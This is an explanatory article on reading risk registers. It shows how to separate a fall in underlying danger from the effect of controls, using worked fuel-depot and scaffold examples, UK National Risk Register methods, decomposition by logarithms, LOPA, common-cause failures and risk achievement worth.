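# How to tell lower underlying risk from effective controls when a risk score falls

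## Why a falling risk score has more than one meaning

A risk register lists the events that an organisation fears, with a score, a named owner and the precautions in place for each. Councils, companies and national governments keep them. Herefordshire Council's *Draft Risk Management Strategy 2025/26* describes the register as a working document that also includes a summary of the actions under way and any comments. This English council keeps registers for single services, for directorates and for the council as a whole, and staff pass a risk upwards when its current owner can do no more about it. The UK government's register for the whole country, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and covers 95 risks, from river floods to attacks on satellites.

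A score in such a register can fall because the underlying danger has shrunk or because precautions are controlling it. In the second case, the danger may be as large as before, and dropping the precautions because the score fell would leave it uncontrolled.

### Likelihood, impact and the score

Most registers rate each event on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Herefordshire Council rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a score between 1 and 25. The UK government plots the two ratings on a grid. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government defines a likelihood rating of 1 as a chance below 0.2%, 2 as 0.2 to 1%, 3 as 1 to 5%, 4 as 5 to 25%, and 5 as anything above 25%. The chance is measured over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats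 can change much faster.

Assessors rate impact from minor to catastrophic, based on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, such as harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy. They rate the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and they rate the likelihood at 4 and the impact as catastrophic. This method applies to sudden events. The government analyses slow-moving problems, such as climate change and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence, separately and with a different method.

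The likelihood ratings are coarse because each boundary between bands is five times the one below it. A probability can fall from 24% to 6% without changing the rating, while a fall from 5.1% to 4.9% lowers the rating from 4 to 3.

### Controls, underlying risk and residual risk

A control is any precaution that makes the feared event less likely or less harmful, such as a flood wall, a second signature on large payments or a stockpile of vaccine. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its own departments, defines controls broadly to include policies, procedures, devices and practices. It also warns that even a carefully designed control might not produce the intended outcome and can introduce new risks.

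Underlying risk, which many registers call inherent or gross risk, is the risk that would exist if a stated set of controls were absent or failed. Residual risk, or net risk, is what remains with the controls working as they now do. A register can record both. Suppose a register rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a score. Before controls, a risk is rated 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so it scores 15. After controls, it is rated 2 and 5, so it scores 10. On these ratings, the controls make the event less likely but don't reduce its impact enough to change the impact rating.

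The drop from 15 to 10 does not mean that a third of the danger has gone, because the ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks does not give a quantity of harm. On the national scale, a step from 3 to 2 could easily represent a fivefold drop in likelihood. The 15 is an estimate of the risk without controls, so it depends on which controls the assessor assumes are absent.

The 10 also needs careful interpretation. Herefordshire Council's strategy tells staff that adding controls, or completing planned actions, "should result in a reduction in the risk rating". A manager can follow that instruction by lowering the score on the day the work is finished, before anybody knows whether it works. In the same strategy, the council tells staff to consider how effective controls are when they score a risk, so a careful risk owner has grounds for waiting. But the council also defines residual risk as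 what remains after all appropriate controls "have been implemented", and a score based on that definition could describe a plan rather than the current risk.

### Demands and failures

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants work with frequencies instead of ranks, and their vocabulary makes the problem easier to see. A demand is an occasion on which harm would follow unless a control worked. At a fuel depot, for example, a demand occurs each time a tank fills past its safe level and only an automatic cut-off valve stands between the fuel and the ground. The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands that the controls fail to stop. The basic relation is

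expected events a year = demands a year × probability of failure on demand

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, treat the average probability of failure on demand as an appropriate measure for safety systems that have to act only rarely. They list the frequency of hazardous events as a separate measure. A likelihood score is meant to estimate this frequency.

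The probability of failure on demand depends on how often the equipment is tested as well as on the equipment itself. A stuck valve can go unnoticed until someone tests it or a tank overfills. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calculates the average probability by multiplying the rate at which dangerous faults arise by the interval between tests, then dividing by two. The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. If a valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.04 a year and the operator tests it every year, it will fail on about 2% of demands. If the operator tests it every ten years, the formula gives 20%, which is slightly too high because the formula is a straight-line approximation.

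HSE restricts the formula to cases with no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test. When demands are much more frequent, one comes almost as soon as the control breaks, so the number of accidents depends on how often the control breaks and hardly at all on the number of demands. Engineers then count dangerous failures per hour. The basic relation also requires the right failure probability. If the storm that floods a site also cuts the power to its pumps, the right probability is that of the pumps failing during a storm, which may be much higher than on a dry day.

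### Two sites with the same residual risk

At one invented depot, Site A, tanks overfill once a year and controls fail 2% of the time. At another, Site B, tanks overfill once in ten years and controls fail 20% of the time.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 2% | 20% |
| Expected events a year, with controls | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected events a year, without controls | 1 | 0.1 |

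Suppose two sites use valves to prevent spills. Without controls, Site A would have a spill every year and Site B one every ten years. With controls, both can expect one spill in fifty years, so a register that records only residual risk would give them the same score. The sites could even use identical valves, tested every year at A and every ten years at B.

The difference matters when the controls change. If worse maintenance raises the failure probability by two percentage points at each site, Site A's expected spills double, from 0.02 to 0.04 a year, while Site B's rise by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.022. Site B has more to gain from better maintenance. If its controls were as reliable as Site A's, its expected spills would fall to 0.002 a year.

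A register that records scores before and after controls would still not separate the two sites on the national likelihood scale. If demands arrive at random, 0.02 events a year gives a chance of about 10% over five years, so both sites rate 4 with controls. Without controls, the five-year chance is about 99% at Site A and 39% at Site B, but both sites rate 5 because the top band covers everything above 25%. To show the tenfold difference in frequency without controls, the register has to record the frequencies as well as the ratings.

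Organisations can have good reasons to combine high underlying risk with strong controls, as Site A does. Herefordshire Council describes a "cautious" attitude to risk as one that may still accept activities with a high inherent risk if the council judges that risk largely controllable. The UK government's *Orange Book* goes further and presents departments' freedom to take on more risk as a benefit of better control. Suppose Site B improves its controls so that they fail a tenth as often. Its expected spills fall to 0.002 a year and its score drops. Encouraged, the managers put ten times as much fuel through the depot, and the tanks overfill ten times as often. Site B now matches Site A, with one demand a year and controls that fail 2% of the time. It has the same residual risk as before the improvement and ten times the underlying risk.

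### Five reasons why a score can fall

A risk score may fall because the controls face fewer or weaker demands. The depot may take fewer deliveries, or fill its tanks more slowly so that operators have time to notice a problem. The underlying risk has then fallen, and there is a case for relaxing some of the controls if the change will last. That case fails if the controls themselves reduced the demands. For example, burglars who stay away because a building has guards may return once the guards leave.

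A score can also fall because the controls have improved. If Site A halves its controls' failure probability to 1%, its expected spills fall to 0.01 a year, but its tanks still overfill once a year. The low score depends on the controls, so dropping them because the score is low would bring back a spill a year. At most, the managers might be able to retire an older control if they can show that the new one has made it redundant.

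A risk score can fall because fewer people or properties are exposed to the hazard. If the depot moves its offices away from the tanks, a spill is just as likely but would hurt fewer people, so the impact rating falls. The same applies to flooding on a larger scale. The UK government cites an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, which could rise to 8 million by 2050 because of climate change. Moving homes off a flood plain reduces the possible damage without changing the river. Planners can match the total amount of protection to what is still exposed, but each household that stays needs the flood wall as much as before, and the exposure returns if people move back.

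A risk score can fall because assessors have corrected an estimate, even when nothing outside the register has changed. The 2026 national register has an example of an upward correction. The government raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to 5, the top rating, after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. A downward correction can justify lighter controls if the old figure exaggerated the demands or the harm, but not if it underrated the controls, because they were then reducing the risk more than anyone had thought.

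The score can also fall because assessors have changed the scale or the scenario. An accident with a frequency of 0.02 events a year rates 4 on the national scale, because assessors look five years ahead for accidents. A malicious act with the same frequency rates 3, because they look only two years ahead and the chance over two years is about 4%. Reclassifying the event from accident to malicious act would lower its score without making it any rarer. Choosing a milder worst case, such as a pandemic that infects a quarter of the population instead of half, could also lower an impact rating. Such a fall is no reason to keep or drop the controls, and the two scores are not comparable until the old one is restated on the new terms. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) incorporated changes to the method behind the national assessment, so a score that differs from an earlier edition's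 may partly reflect the new method.

Several of these can apply at once, and they can move the score in opposite directions. For example, a score may fall while demands are rising if the controls improve faster.

### The ambiguity in a national register

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government writes that the changes in that edition reflect changes in the risk landscape, a better understanding of the risks, and its own efforts to strengthen resilience and to "prevent and deter threats". Changes in the landscape are mostly changes in demands and exposure, while better understanding leads to corrected estimates. Resilience comes from controls. Deterrence is a control that reduces the number of demands, so an assessor could classify its effect as either a change in controls or a change in demands.

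The guide has no figures for how much each of these contributed, but it does give reasons for some entries. The higher rating for water, for example, comes from new analysis, so it doesn't imply that the pipes have decayed. When another risk's rating falls without such an explanation, a planner cannot tell whether the stockpile or response team that deals with it has become less necessary or has caused the improvement. A single residual score cannot settle this because it combines the underlying risk with the effect of the controls. The *Orange Book* asks departments for monitoring that would settle it by establishing whether and how the risks themselves are changing, and how far the controls are operating as intended.

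## Choosing the baseline for risk without controls

Nobody can observe underlying risk while the controls are working, so assessors estimate it by imagining some controls removed. The choice of which controls to remove, called the baseline, can change the estimate more than a real change in the danger would.

An assessor can set the baseline by leaving out every control, only the controls the organisation owns, or one named control at a time while the rest stay in place.

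### One scaffold with four scores

Risktec's *Inherently Confusing*, an article from a risk consultancy, explains inherent and residual risk with the example of a scaffold that has guardrails and fall-arrest harnesses. Invented figures for such a scaffold show how much the baseline matters. A roofing firm uses its own harnesses on a scaffold put up by another company, which owns the guardrails. About once a year, a worker stumbles at the edge. The guardrail fails to stop 1% of stumbles, and the harness fails to hold 5% of the workers who go over. Both companies score the risk of a worker hitting the ground by multiplying its impact, which they rate 4 out of 5, by its likelihood over five years, which they rate on the national bands.

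If the guardrail and the harness fail independently, the expected number of falls is 1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year, or one fall every 2,000 years on average. The other rows give the expected number with controls removed.

| Controls imagined away | Expected falls a year | Chance over five years | Likelihood rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.25% | 2 | 8 |
| Harness | 0.01 | 4.9% | 3 | 12 |
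| Guardrail | 0.05 | 22% | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 1 | 99% | 5 | 20 |

If an assessor removes every control, the scaffold's underlying score is 20. If each company removes only its own control, the roofing firm records 12 and the scaffold company records 16, although the same people are working on the same scaffold. An auditor comparing the two registers could easily conclude that the scaffold company has the more dangerous job. Removing one control at a time puts the 12 and the 16 in a single register, each beside the name of the missing control.

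The baseline should depend on the decision the score is meant to inform. Risktec recommends estimating the risk without controls to screen hazards, because a hazard that is tolerable with no protection needs no further assessment. Removing only the organisation's own controls shows a board what would happen if its safety budget disappeared while suppliers and regulators carried on as before. A manager who wants to drop one control needs an estimate with only that control removed.

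The one-at-a-time method undervalues controls that back each other up. Suppose a worker is clipped to two safety lines, and either can hold a fall. Without one line, the other will probably hold, so the method makes each line look almost worthless. A manager who removed both for that reason would leave the worker unprotected. The register therefore needs an extra estimate for any group of controls that do the same job.

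The wording of the feared event also affects which rating a control lowers. In the table, the harness lowers the likelihood rating because the event is a worker hitting the ground. If the event were a worker going over the edge, the harness would lower the impact rating instead.

### The case against "no controls at all"

Some official definitions seem to call for removing all controls. The 2004 edition of the UK government's *Orange Book* defined inherent risk as the exposure before any action to manage the risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define it as the combination of risk factors that exists without any management actions. Neither definition specifies whose actions count. A roofing firm could read "management actions" as covering only its own harnesses, which gives a score of 12, or the scaffold company's guardrails as well, which gives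 20.

The 2004 *Orange Book* also assumed, in its definition of residual risk, that the action taken is effective, so untested controls can lower the score, as they can under Herefordshire Council's definition. The current edition calls for monitoring both the risks and the operation of the controls, which gives auditors better grounds to challenge such a score.

Taken literally, "no controls at all" doesn't describe any real worksite. A firm would not send roofers up a scaffold without guardrails or harnesses, and if it did, they would move more carefully or refuse to go. The one stumble a year in the example comes from people who know there is a rail. Nobody has records from a site without controls, so the assessor has to make up a number for the risk there. A manager defending a safety budget has a reason to choose a high number, because it makes the controls appear to achieve more.

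Risktec advises assessors estimating the inherent risk of storing oil to assume the tank is there but allow for the chance that it fails. Assuming there is no tank would mean the oil had already spilled onto the floor, and Risktec calls that assumption "perverse".

Historical accident data are also a problem because they come from sites that already had the industry's standard controls. If an assessor looks up how often cranes have dropped their loads, the resulting frequency is closer to residual risk than to inherent risk, even if the assessor enters it in the column for risk before controls. Risktec suggests collecting data on the initiating events instead, such as broken wire ropes or failed hoist brakes, and then working out what the controls contribute.

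A partial baseline avoids most of these difficulties if the assessor states it. For the scaffold, it might be "guardrails in place to the industry standard, harnesses absent". Such sites have existed, so accident records can inform the estimate. Risktec accepts assessing inherent risk with the guardrail in place when guardrails are standard practice, data exist, and the only decision is how to add further protection. The assessor still has to do some guesswork, since workers without harnesses may also take more care, but this baseline is much closer to real conditions than one with no controls.

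People can easily forget the controls that this approach assumes. Risktec warns that when an assessment relies on a tank wall without stating it, nobody may set the design and maintenance requirements that keep the wall sound, and it may then fail more often than estimated. The same could happen with the guardrail. A register with a partial baseline should list each assumed control, its owner and the date of its last inspection.

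The objection therefore rules out the literal version of inherent risk for most purposes, but the stated partial version is still usable. A rough estimate with all controls removed can still help with screening if the assessor records it as a range. In either case, the baseline has to stay the same between reviews. If the roofing firm scores the scaffold with both controls removed one year and only the harness removed the next, the underlying score falls from 20 to 12 even though the site hasn't changed.

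Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Risktec notes that some organisations count existing controls as part of inherent risk and use "residual" for the risk after planned improvements. It proposes a third term, "improved risk", for the effect of additional or revised controls. With separate columns for inherent, residual and improved risk, a manager can record the expected benefit of a planned control without lowering the score for the present risk.

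### Measures that remove the hazard

Some precautions get rid of a danger instead of guarding against it, which engineers call inherently safer design. A chemical plant might replace a toxic solvent with a harmless one, or keep less of the toxic one in stock. The roofing firm might assemble part of the roof on the ground and lift it into place by crane, so that fewer people work at the edge.

These measures are hard to classify in a risk register because they are precautions and so look like controls. If an assessor treats ground assembly as a control, the estimate of risk without controls assumes the roofers are still working on the roof, and the firm gets no credit for changing the job. Treating ground assembly as a change in the work describes what happened more accurately and lowers the estimate of underlying risk.

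If ground assembly halves the number of stumbles, all four frequencies in the table halve, and expected falls with both controls working drop to 0.00025 a year. A harness that fails half as often would produce the same residual figure, but the frequency without the harness would stay at 0.01 and the frequency without either control would stay at 1. Either change lowers the residual score from 8 to 4, but only ground assembly makes the scaffold less dangerous when the controls fail.

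A practical way to classify a measure is to ask what would happen if everyone neglected it. Guardrails work loose and harnesses fray when neglected, so both are controls. Removing a solvent from the plant lowers the underlying risk, because a solvent that is no longer stored there cannot leak, however poor the maintenance. The oil tank in Risktec's example is an ordinary part of the plant, but it is also a control by this test because its wall can corrode. Reducing a stock is a mixed case, since it removes some of the material but the rest still depends on valves and alarms.

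When a measure removes a hazard, the assessor should lower the underlying score and record the date, the design decision and anything that would bring the hazard back. For the roofing firm, that could be a client who insists on assembly in place, or a shortage of cranes. Someone should be responsible for watching for that condition, because a purchasing manager can reverse a substitution without realising that it was a safety measure. Any new danger the method introduces, such as a load falling from the crane, needs a separate entry.

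### How the UK assesses national risks

The UK National Risk Register shows how hard it can be to identify the baseline behind a published score. Each entry starts from a reasonable worst-case scenario, usually written by the department responsible for the risk. The UK government asks for a challenging yet plausible scenario in its internal guidance for the classified assessment behind the register. Using this kind of scenario for every risk prevents assessors from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

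The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* gives examples of the 1 to 5 impact scale. One to eight deaths rate a 1, 41 to 200 a 3, and more than 1,000 a 5. Economic costs range from millions of pounds at 1 to tens of billions at 5. Assessors rate each of the seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the ratings into one impact score. A control that prevents deaths but not economic damage may therefore change the overall score only slightly.

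Likelihood is now scored over five years, or two for malicious acts, but earlier scores used a shorter window. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a report based on its review of the 2019 national assessment, describes a method that selected risks that could occur within two years but scored their likelihood over one. The 2020 register also scored likelihood over one year, using the same percentage boundaries as today. A natural hazard with a 2% chance each year would have fallen in the third band in 2020 and falls in the fourth now, although its frequency has not changed.

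According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, assessors of malicious acts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage. For other risks, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. In both cases, assessors also attach a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions in the analysis.

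### Whether the UK scores count existing controls

The guide to the 2026 register does not specify whether likelihood and impact are scored before or after accounting for existing precautions. Neither does the Cabinet Office's account of the 2023 method or the methodology chapter of the 2025 edition. An entry can still describe a precaution assumed in its scenario, so a planner should check the entry before relying on its score.

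The likelihood ratings probably include at least some existing controls. A target's vulnerability depends on its guards, locks and software updates, so an assessor who rates vulnerability as it is today has already counted them. For accidents and natural hazards, past records reflect the precautions in force at the time, as Risktec's crane example shows. The government also says some changes in the 2026 edition came from its efforts to prevent and deter threats, which makes more sense if the scores respond to controls.

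Impact is harder to interpret. The 2025 edition lists the capabilities responders would need if the event happened, which suggests that assessors picture harm that a response could still reduce. But a scenario set in Britain presumably includes working hospitals and fire services, and the published method has no general rule on how much of their help to assume. It is safest to treat the likelihood in a UK score as mostly residual and the baseline for its impact as uncertain.

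The likelihood score for a conventional attack on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3 between the 2023 and 2025 editions. The summary of changes gives no cause. Better protection of the sites or weaker intent among attackers could explain the fall. The score is also an average of several scenarios, which the government groups to protect sensitive information, so a change in a few of them could have moved it.

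Using a baseline after controls can even remove a risk from the list. Under its internal guidance, the UK government generally includes a risk only if its chance of occurring in the next year is at least 1 in 100,000. It keeps risks below that threshold under review and reconsiders them later. If precautions had pushed a danger below the threshold, it could leave the main assessment, and planners who relied on the list would no longer see why the precautions were worth paying for.

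### Criticisms of the method and the government's response

In a review commissioned by the Cabinet Office in January 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people in government departments, local emergency planning bodies and other public organisations. It concluded that assessors should state any mitigation they assume when they rate impact, because hidden assumptions make a scenario's effects harder to understand. Other organisations' actions can also change the result. Closing schools, for example, may keep more staff at home than the scenario allows for.

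The Academy also proposed replacing the usual grid of likelihood and impact with one of impact and preparedness. Assessors would rate the unmitigated impact of several versions of each event, then separately rate how well prevention, existing mitigations, response plans and recovery arrangements would deal with the event. Better preparation would improve a risk's preparedness rating without changing its unmitigated impact. A fall in unmitigated impact would mean the danger or the number of people exposed had changed, or that assessors had revised their estimate.

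This comes close to recording underlying risk and controls separately. The Academy suggests that organisations ask whether their risks are falling because of "improvements in preparedness or reductions in impact", and warns against cutting funding for risks they are well prepared for, especially those that are likely to occur. Its reviewers tried the approach on a flooding scenario with participants including the Environment Agency, and recommended a pilot on a single risk.

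The proposal has weaknesses as a way of tracking underlying risk. It treats likelihood as secondary, so a hazard could become twice as frequent without moving on the grid. The Academy acknowledges that likelihood remains useful for some risks, particularly natural hazards, but did not investigate how to add it. The preparedness rating may cover planned measures as well as those in place, which would let an organisation improve its position before the new measures work. As with the scaffold, an assessor would also still have to define "without mitigation", for example by stating whether the imagined river in a flood assessment has its embankments.

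In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, recommended supplementing the likelihood rating for sudden events with an assessment of vulnerability. This would cover existing mitigations, their effectiveness, and the plans and capability for responding to a crisis. CLTR also pointed out that the register's 2020 edition briefly described what the government was doing about each risk, while the 2023 edition left out most preparedness measures. This made it harder for readers of the newer edition to work out which precautions a score reflected.

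The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended that the UK government and devolved administrations stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. It asked them to assess a wider range of scenarios and to consider how to prevent and mitigate an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences. More scenarios would help in choosing the baseline if some were based on different controls, for example one pandemic scenario with a working contact-tracing system and one without.

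The government has adopted part of this advice. The Academy reports that many of its recommendations went into the 2021/22 assessment. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* says the review led the government to release more risk information, separate slow-moving risks from sudden ones, and include variations on the worst case where they need different planning. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK government said it had strengthened the national assessment with more external challenge. But the 2026 guide still plots likelihood against impact without stating a baseline for either.

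## Splitting a fall in the score into its causes

An assessor who has fixed the baseline can work out how much of a fall in risk came from the danger and how much from the controls. The method treats the risk as a product of factors, compares each factor at two dates and divides the change in total risk among the factors that changed. It needs frequencies and probabilities instead of ratings.

### Writing the risk as a product

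The relation between demands and failures extends to cover the people in harm's way:

expected harm a year = demands a year × probability that each control fails × people exposed × harm to each person exposed

When several controls act in sequence, the formula must include the probability that each control fails given that the earlier ones have failed. An assessor who only wants to know how often the event happens can leave out exposure and harm.

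The assessor estimates every factor at both dates, using the same event, baseline and method. If this year's analysis corrected an old estimate, the assessor must recalculate last year's figure using the new knowledge. The difference between last year's published and recalculated figures is the correction, and only the rest of the change in the score needs a real-world cause.

Suppose the two fuel depots, Site A and Site B, each had a rate of 0.5 demands a year on its controls last year, and the controls failed 20% of the time. The expected number of spills at each site was then 0.1 a year. It is now 0.02 at both, a fall of 80%.

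| | Last year | Now | Now ÷ last year | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A: demands a year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Site A: failure on demand | 20% | 2% | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Site A: spills a year | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Site B: demands a year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Site B: failure on demand | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Site B: spills a year | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The last column uses logarithms, so the entries for the factors add up to the entry for the total. A doubling counts as +0.69 and a halving as −0.69, whatever the starting level. At Site A, ln 2 plus ln 0.1 equals ln 0.2. More demands doubled the risk, while better controls cut it to a tenth, a change more than three times as large on the log scale. If the controls had stayed the same, the expected number of spills at Site A would now be 0.2 a year, twice last year's figure. At Site B, the whole fall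 came from fewer demands.

Each additional factor adds a row. If Site A had also moved half its staff away from the tanks, exposure would contribute −0.69, and the expected harm to staff would have fallen to a tenth of last year's level instead of a fifth. A control installed during the year has a failure probability of 1 at the earlier date, because it stopped nothing then.

The split shows which factor changed, but the assessor still has to find out why. A control that deters thieves, for example, reduces the number of demands, so its effect appears in the row for demands.

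### Why plain differences leave a remainder

A manager may prefer to see the result in spills a year. If both factors have changed, changing one at a time while holding the other at last year's value gives effects that don't add up to the total change. For Site A, doubling the demands with the old controls adds 0.1 spills a year, and improving the controls with the old demands removes 0.09. These add up to a rise of 0.01, but spills fell by 0.08. The difference of −0.09 is an interaction term. The better controls also prevented most of the spills that the extra demands would have caused, and neither calculation includes that reduction.

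Changing the factors in sequence removes the remainder but makes the answer depend on the order. Doubling the demands adds 0.1 if demands change first, but only 0.01 if the controls change first, because by then the controls stop nearly everything.

Economists have long faced the same problem when splitting a change in spending into the effects of prices and quantities. *Decomposition analysis* (De Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) reviews the solutions and calls a method "ideal" if it treats both factors alike and leaves no remainder. Using only the first year's values fails that test. Two methods that pass are the Bennet method, which averages the result at the old and new values of the other factor, and a method based on the logarithmic mean. The logarithmic mean of two numbers is their difference divided by the logarithm of their ratio. For Site A it is 0.08 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.05. Multiplying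 each logarithm in the table by this number converts it to spills a year.

| Method, for Site A | Due to demands | Due to controls | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's values | +0.100 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| Bennet average | +0.055 | −0.135 | 0 |
| Logarithmic mean | +0.034 | −0.114 | 0 |

The two complete methods still give different figures for how many spills the controls prevented. More data would not resolve the difference, because dividing an interaction between the causes requires a convention. No convention is needed to state the ratios, which show that demands doubled and the controls fail a tenth as often. A register should therefore record the ratios, and add a split in spills a year only where one is needed for a budget, using the same method every year.

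The version in spills a year is necessary when harm can occur by several routes. If a depot can spill fuel through an overfilled tank or a burst hose, its total is the sum of the two, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms as the logarithm of a product does. The assessor has to split the change for each route separately and then add the results. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide for energy analysts, who use a method of this kind to explain changes in energy use.

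A factor that has dropped to zero has no logarithm, but De Boer and Rodrigues note that a tiny positive number can replace the zero. With the logarithmic mean, nearly all of the change then goes to that factor, which is sensible if the depot has stopped storing fuel.

### Laying out the factors

Process engineers have a standard way to write a risk as a product, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). For one cause and one consequence, they estimate how often the cause arises and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. At a depot, a level gauge might stick once in ten years, the operator might miss the alarm one time in ten, and the cut-off valve might fail one time in a hundred. The product is one spill in 10,000 years.

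Exposure affects the score through two further kinds of probability, which AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, distinguishes by where they fall in the sequence of events. Enabling conditions, such as the tank being filled at the time, apply before the release. Conditional modifiers, such as somebody standing nearby, generally apply after it. Both can change from year to year without any change to the controls, so each needs its own row in the split.

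LOPA is designed to give a rough answer. Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, and Massello describe its result as an order-of-magnitude approximation that is valid if the analyst follows the rules (*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, 2026). A fivefold fall like the one at the depots is smaller than an order of magnitude, so a LOPA built on generic values can list the factors behind it but can't reliably show how much each contributed.

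A common misuse of failure values makes the split misleading as well as rough. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts take these values from a published list without checking that their own equipment achieves them or maintaining it so that it does. If an assessor enters the same listed value at both dates, the controls will appear unchanged and the whole change in the estimate will appear to come from demands or exposure, even if the valves have been rusting. If the assessor switches to a more favourable listed value, the controls will appear to have improved when nobody has improved them.

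The improvement credited to a control also depends on which equipment is counted as part of it. A pressure relief valve cannot work if someone has left the isolation valve beside it closed. In studies that several companies shared, the relief valve itself failed on 0.1 to 2% of demands, while the probability of a closed isolation valve was about 1 to 4%, even with a tag marking it as sealed open. If a relief valve fails on 2% of demands and the isolation valve beside it is closed 3% of the time, together they fail on about 5% of demands. A relief valve ten times as reliable would lower that only to about 3.2%. A split that counted the relief valve alone would credit the controls with a tenfold improvement, when failures had dropped by about a third.

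A bow-tie diagram shows the same factors as a picture, with the feared event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and each control on the line it interrupts. Demands go at the left edge, preventive controls between the causes and the event, and exposure and harm on the right. BowTie Pro's *Layer of Protection Analysis LOPA*, a guide from a company that sells software for these diagrams, shows users how to run the LOPA calculation on their own scenarios. The diagram is most useful for spotting a control that appears on several lines, such as one operator who has to answer three different alarms. Those lines can look independent even though they all depend on the same person.

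### Failures that controls share

Multiplying failure probabilities is right only if the controls fail independently. Two independent controls that each fail on 10% of demands will both fail on 1%. If a tenth of each control's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that cause disables both controls on 1% of demands. Each control also fails from separate causes on 9% of demands, and these failures coincide on 0.81%. The pair therefore fails on about 1.8% of demands, nearly twice the figure for independent controls.

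This calculation is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having a backup. If beta is 10%, adding a third control of the same kind, exposed to the same power cut, would only reduce the rate at which all the controls fail together from 1.8% of demands to about 1.1%. For three independent controls, that rate would be 0.1%.

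Shared failures also distort the attribution, and the distortion grows as the controls improve. If each of the two controls improves from failing on 10% of demands to 1%, and beta (the fraction of each control's failures that are shared) stays at a tenth, the pair goes from failing on 1.8% of demands to about 0.11%. That is a seventeenfold improvement, but an assessor who assumed independence would report a hundredfold improvement. Shared causes account for a little over half of the pair's failures at the start and more than nine-tenths at the end, when further work on either control alone achieves very little.

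Software is especially prone to this because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to digital control systems where redundant software components can fail together. Such a failure requires a shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components. Under this account, two identical programs reading different sensors have less in common than two reading the same one, so the assessor has to examine both the code and how the copies are used.

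A risk score can also fall because safeguards are wrongly modelled as independent. Bridges and colleagues have seen organisations take one safety system, with two sensors, two valves and a single logic unit, and model it as two separate systems. This lowers the calculated failure probability, although a failure of the logic unit can still disable both. The score in the risk register then falls only because the model changed. They also advise against counting the same work group twice in one scenario, because whatever made a shift miss the first alarm may make it miss the second.

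When layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues say, LOPA cannot be used and the analyst needs an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree follows an accident forwards through the success or failure of each system in turn, while a fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A glossary from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, illustrates both with a parachute jump in which the jumper dies only if the main and reserve parachutes both fail. If one careless person packed both, that mistake needs a separate branch. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, warns that an operator who both runs the process and responds to its alarms is hard to treat as an independent layer, and that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems.

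When controls share a cause of failure, the simplest way to split the fall in the score is to treat them as one group with one failure probability and compare the group at the two dates.

### Risk achievement worth

The split explains how the score reached its present level. A manager thinking of relaxing a control also wants to know how much the present risk depends on that control. Nuclear engineers measure this with risk achievement worth, which is the risk with the control assumed failed, divided by the present risk. The NRC's glossary also allows it to be expressed as the difference between the two.

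The risk achievement worth of the controls is the factor by which the spill rate would rise if they failed. At Site A, the rate would rise from 0.02 to 1 spill a year, a factor of 50. At Site B, it would rise from 0.02 to 0.1, a factor of 5. The two depots have the same residual score, but Site A now depends far more on its controls. Last year the factor was 5 at both sites.

The measure comes from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC. The report pairs it with risk reduction worth, the amount by which the risk would fall if a feature were perfectly reliable. Analysts can use risk reduction worth to help choose improvements, and risk achievement worth to help decide which features most need maintenance and reliability checks. Perfect controls would prevent 0.02 spills a year at either depot, so risk reduction worth,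 measured as a difference, is the same for both.

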